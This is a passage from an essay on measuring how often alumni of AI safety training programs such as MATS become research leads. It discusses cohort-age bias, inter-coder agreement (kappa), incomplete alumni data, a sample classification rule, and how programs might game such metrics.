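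In another invented example, two equally good programs have cohorts of 50 people. In every cohort, one person has founded an organization after one year, three have after two years, and five have after three years, with no more after that. The older program's cohorts finished one, two, three and four years ago, and the newer program's finished one and two years ago.

| | Founders so far | Alumni | Rate |
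|---|---|---|---|
| Older program | 1 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 14 | 200 | 7% |
| Newer program | 1 + 3 = 4 | 100 | 4% |

The older program seems almost twice as good. An evaluator can remove the bias toward older programs by counting only what people had achieved within two years of finishing, and leaving out cohorts that finished less than two years ago. The older program then has 9 founders among 150 alumni and the newer one has 3 among 50, which is 6% for both.

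To count who met the criterion within two years of finishing a program, the evaluator needs the dates when each person finished and first met the criterion. This is another reason to collect person-level data. A list of current founders doesn't show which of them had founded something by the two-year mark.

Leaving out alumni who finished recently is an easier solution. MATS does this when it says that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active startups. But it helps only a little if one program's remaining alumni finished in 2022 and another's in 2024.

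The right waiting period also depends on the criterion. An alumnus can supervise a SPAR project within months, but outsiders may need two or three years to take up an agenda. Twelve months might therefore be a reasonable wait for supervising but would be far too short for adoption. A program may rank well on supervising and badly on adoption just because it is young.

Comparing programs at equal age discards the most recent cohorts, which are the best guide to what a program is like now, especially if it has changed its mentors or admissions. The comparison also doesn't correct for changes in funding and the job market, so evaluators should, where possible, compare cohorts that finished at about the same time.

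### The MATS cohort table

A survey of MATS alumni shows the effect of changing the outcome, though it compares cohorts of one program rather than several programs. MATS ran the survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An analysis breaks down 106 of them by the last cohort each person attended.

The analysis is unsigned, but it almost certainly comes from MATS, because it belongs to a larger study that uses the program's internal application data. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, another part of that study, credits someone called Sanyu with noticing an error in an application form. MATS's profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* identifies him as the program manager who runs the application process.

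| Cohort | People | Any publication | Later funding | AI safety organization | Leading AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 87% |
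| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% |

Cohort 8.0 ties for first on employment in AI safety, at 100%, but ranks second to last on publications and last on later funding, at 20%. A funder could rank it among the best cohorts or as the worst, depending on which outcome they use.

None of these columns matches one of the five criteria. Funding comes closest to the grant criterion, but that column could include a stipend for someone who is still learning. A contributor can count in any of the other columns.

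Cohort 8.0 shares the top employment score with four other cohorts. Chetverikov and colleagues point out that a ranking can give tied entries the best of the places they share, the worst, or anything in between, so Cohort 8.0 could rank first, third or fifth on the same data.

Cohort 8.0's last place on funding is just as fragile. Three of its 15 members reported funding, compared with four of the 18 in cohort 8.1. If one more member of 8.0 had reported funding, 8.1 would have been last. The group labeled 5.1 has a perfect score on all four outcomes, but it contains only four people, and the Wilson interval for four out of four runs from 51% to 100%.

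Time since the program varies even more than group size. Cohort 4.0 took part in summer 2023, two years before the survey. Cohort 8.0 took part in summer 2025, so its members answered during the program or within weeks of finishing, when they had hardly had time to win a grant. Across the five cohorts whose numbers end in zero, the share with later funding falls from the oldest to the newest: 90%, 83%, 45%, 30% and 20%.

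Lack of time explains this pattern better than a decline in the quality of fellows, since there is some evidence that quality held steady. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. Over the first three of those cohorts, the share of fellows with later funding fell by more than half. Fewer grants may also have been available, and recent fellows who found jobs quickly may not have needed a grant.

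The cohorts whose numbers end in .1 appear to be extensions for fellows who continued their research. The table assigns people to the last cohort they attended, so someone who did both 8.0 and 8.1 appears only in 8.1. The 8.0 group therefore excludes many of the fellows who won a place in the extension, and may look worse than the summer cohort really was.

MATS warns that the survey was optional and attracted engaged and successful alumni, so its results are better read as an upper bound. This bias may be strongest in the older cohorts, since people who left the field have had more time to lose touch. Missing answers lower the counts, because the analysis treats them as "no", so someone who skipped the question on funding is counted as having received none.

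The employment figures have a more serious problem. The text accompanying the table gives the share working at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more across cohorts, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The table also lists all 18 members of cohort 8.1 as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organizations. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone counts in both categories, perhaps because they work on a company's safety team. The analysis may have misclassified employers. Until someone explains these figures, the 100% for cohort 8.0 is too doubtful to use as evidence of what its members went on to do.

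MATS could produce a much better table from the same alumni by asking each person when they first received a grant, founded an organization, headed a team or supervised a project. It could then show what each cohort had achieved after 12 and 24 months, with blanks for cohorts that haven't reached those points. Cohort 8.0 would already have 12-month figures, but its 24-month entry would stay blank until late 2027.

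## Can two people apply the same definition and get the same list?

To fill in a table like that, someone has to decide which alumni meet each criterion. Social scientists call this person a coder. If two coders apply the same definition to the same alumni and get different lists, a program's score depends partly on who did the coding.

### Agreement and kappa

In an invented example, two coders decide which of a program's 100 alumni are research leads.

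| | Coder B: lead | Coder B: not a lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: lead | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Coder A: not a lead | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree about 8 + 80 = 88 people, so their raw agreement is 88%. This sounds good, but 80 of the 88 are people whom neither coder considered a lead. When leads are rare, two coders who handed out the label at random would also agree about most people. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

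kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder calls 14% of the alumni leads. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would say "lead" for 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196 of the alumni and "not a lead" for 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.7396. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.7592, so

kappa = (0.88 − 0.7592) ÷ (1 − 0.7592) = 0.1208 ÷ 0.2408 ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These coders' kappa is about halfway between. The estimate is rough because it covers only 100 alumni, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.77.

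Agreement looks worse when we compare the lists themselves. Both coders named the same 8 people, and each named 6 more that the other didn't, so only 8 of the 20 people named are on both lists. Yet each coder would report that 14% of the alumni are leads, so a funder who compared only the totals would think the coders agreed perfectly.

Raw agreement is even more misleading for a very rare achievement, such as setting an agenda that others adopt. Suppose each coder names three of 100 people, and only one person is on both lists. Raw agreement rises to 96%, mostly because the coders agree that 95 people don't qualify, but kappa falls to 0.31.

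Two coders can have a high kappa and still produce the wrong list. If both counted everyone with the title "Research Lead" at AI Safety Camp, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would include people who were only trying out the role.

### A test with PhD alumni

American universities have tried to agree on how to classify the careers of people with biomedical PhDs. Stayart, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes*, tested categories that several institutions had developed together in 2017. Six coders classified 572 alumni, using each person's job title, employer and LinkedIn profile or a similar page. The coders then discussed their disagreements and revised the categories and the written guidance. In a second round, eight coders, five of them from the first round, classified 219 other alumni.

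The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for more than two coders. Stayart and colleagues treated 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value. The two coders in the invented example would score about 0.50 on this measure too.

| What the coders classified | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sector, such as government or academia | 0.83 | 0.90 |
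| Type of career, such as mainly research or mainly teaching | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Job function, such as group leader or research staff | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Of these, job function bears most directly on who is a research lead, and it was the hardest to classify. In the first round, all six coders chose the same job function for only 36% of the alumni. "Group Leader" was one of the seven categories that caused the most disagreement.

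Stayart and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the more detailed guidance. Some of the improvement may have come from merging five categories for university faculty into two, and from the returning coders' practice. But the three new coders did almost as well as the returning ones, so written guidance can probably replace much of the experience. All the coders worked in career development for PhD scientists, however, so people without that background might do worse.

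Coders in the first round were supposed to put someone in the "tenure-track faculty" category only if they were absolutely certain. As a result, they put none of the 572 alumni in it, though some probably had tenure-track jobs. A rule for research leads could fail in the same way if coders had to answer "no" whenever they were unsure.

Under the final definition, a group leader is someone "clearly responsible for funding and managing a research group". Coders can look for evidence of funding and management, but neither shows who chose the research problem. Even if all coders applied this definition identically, they would count some managers who aren't research leads.

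### Public records and judgment

For AI safety, the five criteria differ in how much a coder can look up.

| Criterion | What a coder can often look up | What a coder has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a grant | Recipient, amount and date | Whether the recipient designed the project |
| Founding an organization or heading a team | Founders and launch date; some team heads | Who decides what the researchers study |
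| Supervising | Names on mentor lists | Whether the mentor designed the projects |
| Adoption | Later papers and funding calls | Whether their authors took up the agenda |
| Authorship | The text and its authors | Whether it sets out an agenda, and whose ideas it contains |

Coders will probably agree most about grants and foundings, and least about adoption and about who directs a team inside a company. For adoption, two careful coders could read the same paper's introduction and disagree about whether its authors were following someone's agenda.

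Even for grants, the requirement that identifies leads, that the project be the person's own design, is harder to apply than the rest of the rule. If an evaluator drops it, coders will agree more often but will also count more people who aren't leads. It is better to keep the requirement and have coders record the facts and their judgment in separate columns. Readers could then see whether two coders disagreed because one missed a grant or because they interpreted the same grant differently.

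Agreement within one team of coders doesn't make its results comparable with another team's, as the universities' different local rules for the REF showed.

### Clay's 647 profiles

Coders can also get different lists because they start with different people. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for example, draws on 647 profiles, which include only 218 of the 446 alumni that MATS claimed.

Suppose a coder found 30 research leads among the 218 profiles, or 14%. (This number and the rates below are invented.) The true rate for all 446 would depend on how many of the other 228 are research leads.

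| Who the missing 228 are | Share who are leads | Leads among all 446 |
|---|---|---|
| People much like those in the dataset | 14% | 61 (14%) |
| Mostly people who left AI safety | 3% | 37 (8%) |
| Mostly senior people who no longer list the fellowship | 25% | 87 (20%) |

The profiles can't show which of these is closest to the truth. More profiles would help only if the coder looked for the people who are hard to find.

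Incomplete LinkedIn profiles can also distort comparisons between programs. Clay notes that people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships there. If a research lead attended both SPAR and MATS but lists only MATS, a coder will credit only MATS.

Evaluators can solve this by starting with the program's own records. *Identification and Classification of PhD/Postdoc Alumni Career Outcomes* (2016), a protocol from the Graduate Division of the University of California, San Francisco, begins with a single list of alumni compiled from sources such as registrar and program records. Staff then search the web for each person's current job, checking that they have found the right person. The list also includes each person's adviser. An AI safety program could similarly list each fellow's mentor, which an evaluator would need to check whether the fellow had moved on from the mentor's research.

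Clay also estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined that, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and was "eyeballing it a bit". He had warned that the figure was preliminary, and it may be roughly right. But a second coder couldn't reproduce it without knowing, for example, whether to include the about 30 people Clay classified as working at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams.

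### Undefined outcomes

Training programs often leave their outcomes undefined as well. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 AI safety training programs had published about their results. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran. BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define the term, so one coder might count a policy internship and another only a permanent job.

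A program that doesn't fix its measures in advance can later pick whichever definition its alumni happen to satisfy, as the three invented programs in the previous section could. After the audit, ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, published an impact assessment. It had fixed its measures before surveying its alumni, but not before the cohorts ran. It therefore couldn't choose measures to suit the survey answers, though its staff may already have known roughly how some alumni were doing.

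A definition should also specify which alumni it covers and as of what date. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* gives the same percentage for alumni who graduated before 2025. MATS's website gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. The lower figure could reflect the newer alumni, people leaving the field or the website's slightly different wording. All three statements could be accurate, but without dates and a fixed definition, we can't use them to tell whether MATS's results are improving.

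### Asking experts instead

An evaluator could skip the detailed rules and ask people who know the alumni's work. A mentor may remember who thought of a project, which no public record shows. An expert could also recognize the hypothetical DeepMind engineer from the first section as a lead, despite the job title.

Experts still need a procedure. For REF 2021, the University of Bath had panels of senior staff assess research independence from anonymized reports, and kept each panel's membership fixed so that its decisions would be consistent. A concrete question also helps. MATS asked mentors which scholars could found a new research organization, which is clearer than asking whether someone is "independent".

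More general ratings may not distinguish independence from other good qualities. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyzed mentors' ratings of fellows in four cohorts. The page is part of the same unsigned study as the alumni survey analysis in the previous section, so MATS almost certainly published it.

Mentors had rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the program's mission. Principal component analysis of these four scores found the weighted combination that varied most between fellows. This combination would account for about 25% of the total variance if the scores were unrelated, and 100% if they always rose and fell together.

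| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained by the first component | By the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% |

The accompanying text gives the first component's share of the variance as 60% to 80%, but the highest figure in the table is 69%. If every pair of the four scores had the same correlation, r, the first component would explain (1 + 3r) ÷ 4 of the variance. A share of 60% to 69% would then mean a correlation of about 0.47 to 0.59, so the scores are clearly related but not interchangeable.

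MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high scores for everything. That is plausible, but the qualities may also go together in reality, since someone who knows a subject well will usually carry out research on it better. The analysis can't separate these explanations.

Independence wasn't one of the four scores, so this is only indirect evidence. But if mentors find it hard to separate research execution from alignment with a mission, they may well give high marks for independence to any fellow who impresses them, including an excellent research contributor. MATS could test this by having two people who know the same fellow rate independence and research execution separately. If raters can tell the two qualities apart, one person's rating of independence should match the other's rating of independence better than the other's rating of execution.

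Different experts can also reach different conclusions about the same fellow. During the program, fellows write a research plan, which reviewers score. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared those scores with the mentors' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0, where 0 means no relationship. Reviewers and mentors may have been assessing different things, since writing a good plan isn't the same as carrying it out. But an evaluator who chose the best fellows by their plan scores would get a very different list from one who used the mentors' ratings.

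Experts are most useful for answering a specific question needed to apply a rule, such as "Who proposed this project?" If an evaluator just asks them to name the leads, each expert has to invent a definition.

### A sample rule

A complete rule for founding an organization or heading a team might read as follows.

1. Include everyone who started the program and was due to finish between January 1, 2022 and December 31, 2023. Take their names from the program's enrollment records.
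2. Answer "yes" if, within 36 months of that finishing date, the person had spent at least 12 months in total deciding what two or more other researchers worked on, as the founder of a research organization or the head of a research team.
3. Accept a dated page from the organization or its funder, or written confirmation from one of those researchers, if it shows who made the decisions. A job title, the person's own profile or the program's publicity isn't enough.
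4. Judge joint founders separately. Each one who shared in decisions about the research counts as one person, and a co-founder who handled only operations doesn't count. Report the number of organizations as well as the number of people.
5. Answer "no" only if there is evidence that the person did something else during that period. Otherwise answer "unknown". Publish one rate that treats every unknown as "no" and another that treats every unknown as "yes".
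6. Apply the same test to the period before each person started the program, and report separately those who had already passed it.
7. Have two coders with no ties to the programs work separately, using files from which someone else has removed the program's name. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and publish the kappa from before that step.
8. Publish the rule before collecting any results, and ignore anything that happens after December 31, 2026.

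Including everyone who started keeps a program from improving its rate by leaving out people who quit.

Under this rule, Marius Hobbhahn, who attended MATS in winter 2022–23, should be an easy "yes" because Apollo Research's launch post and job advertisements describe his role and his team. Nina Panickssery, who attended MATS in summer 2023, would be "unknown" unless a colleague confirmed whether she had directed other researchers' work at Anthropic. If coders had to choose between "yes" and "no", they might guess from her publications and reach different answers.

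Unknowns can make the result much less precise. If coders mark 12 of a program's 100 alumni "yes", 68 "no" and 20 "unknown", the program's rate is somewhere between 12% and 32%. Reporting only 12% would hide the fact that the coders couldn't classify a fifth of the alumni.

Removing the program's name should keep coders from giving MATS alumni the benefit of the doubt because MATS is prestigious. Many coders would still recognize Hobbhahn, but removing the name should help with less famous people. Alumni should also be able to correct the facts in their files, though the coders would still decide what those facts meant. The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 list of principles for evaluating research, recommends letting researchers check the data about themselves.

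Applying the rule would take more work than the coding in the PhD study, where coders spent an average of 1 minute and 40 seconds on each person. If each file took 20 minutes, two coders who each reviewed all 500 alumni would need about 333 hours between them. An evaluator should therefore try the rule on a small sample first. The sample should include plenty of likely leads, because a random 50 alumni might contain only two or three. If kappa were below about 0.70, the coders could discuss their disagreements, rewrite the unclear parts and test the new version on different people.

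### How programs could game it

When a rule is precise, programs know exactly what they have to produce. Under the sample rule, a program could hire some of its own alumni to head small teams for 12 months, much as it can raise its supervision rate by appointing alumni as mentors. It could also encourage fellows to found research organizations when they would do better work in a job. Either approach would improve the program's figures but might not give the field any more capable leads.

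Hicks and Wouters describe a similar problem in Australia, which in the 1990s funded university research largely by the number of papers each institution published. By 2000, a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars to a university. Australian researchers published more papers, but in less-cited journals, which suggests that quality fell. Hicks and Wouters conclude that evaluators should always use several indicators, because relying on one encourages gaming.

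Reporting all five criteria side by side would make some tricks easy to notice. Suppose a program with 50 fellows asks each of them to post a research agenda at the end of the summer, and 30 of the posts meet the authorship criterion. The program's authorship rate would rise to 60%, but if outsiders ignored the posts, its adoption rate would stay near zero. A funder who saw both rates would know to read some of the agendas.

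Using several measures doesn't help if the same trick raises all of them. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of testing students on more subjects, which doesn't stop them from cheating. Similarly, a training program could raise all its measures by admitting people who are already senior. They are more likely to win grants, found organizations, supervise juniors and write influential agendas, whatever the program teaches them. The sixth part of the sample rule identifies people who were already leads when they started. It can't identify people who were about to become leads anyway, so a program could still gain by admitting them.

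A program that evaluates itself can also advertise only its best result. Funders could refuse to consider a program's rate for one criterion unless it also supplied its rates for the others.

Manheim also suggests keeping a measure secret, or choosing it after people have acted, so that nobody can aim for it. This would make the sample rule harder to game, but programs couldn't check whether the evaluator had chosen a measure that favored one of them. A fairer option is to publish the rule, then pick some alumni at random and investigate them more closely, including by interviewing the people they supposedly led. A program that had given its alumni empty titles would risk exposure, and it wouldn't know in advance which alumni the evaluator would check.

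Funders can also reduce the incentive to cheat. Manheim recommends using a measure as a standard to reach rather than a number to maximize. For example, a funder might require evidence that a program regularly produces some research leads, then decide how much money to give on other grounds. A program that had already met the standard would gain little from falsely claiming more leads.
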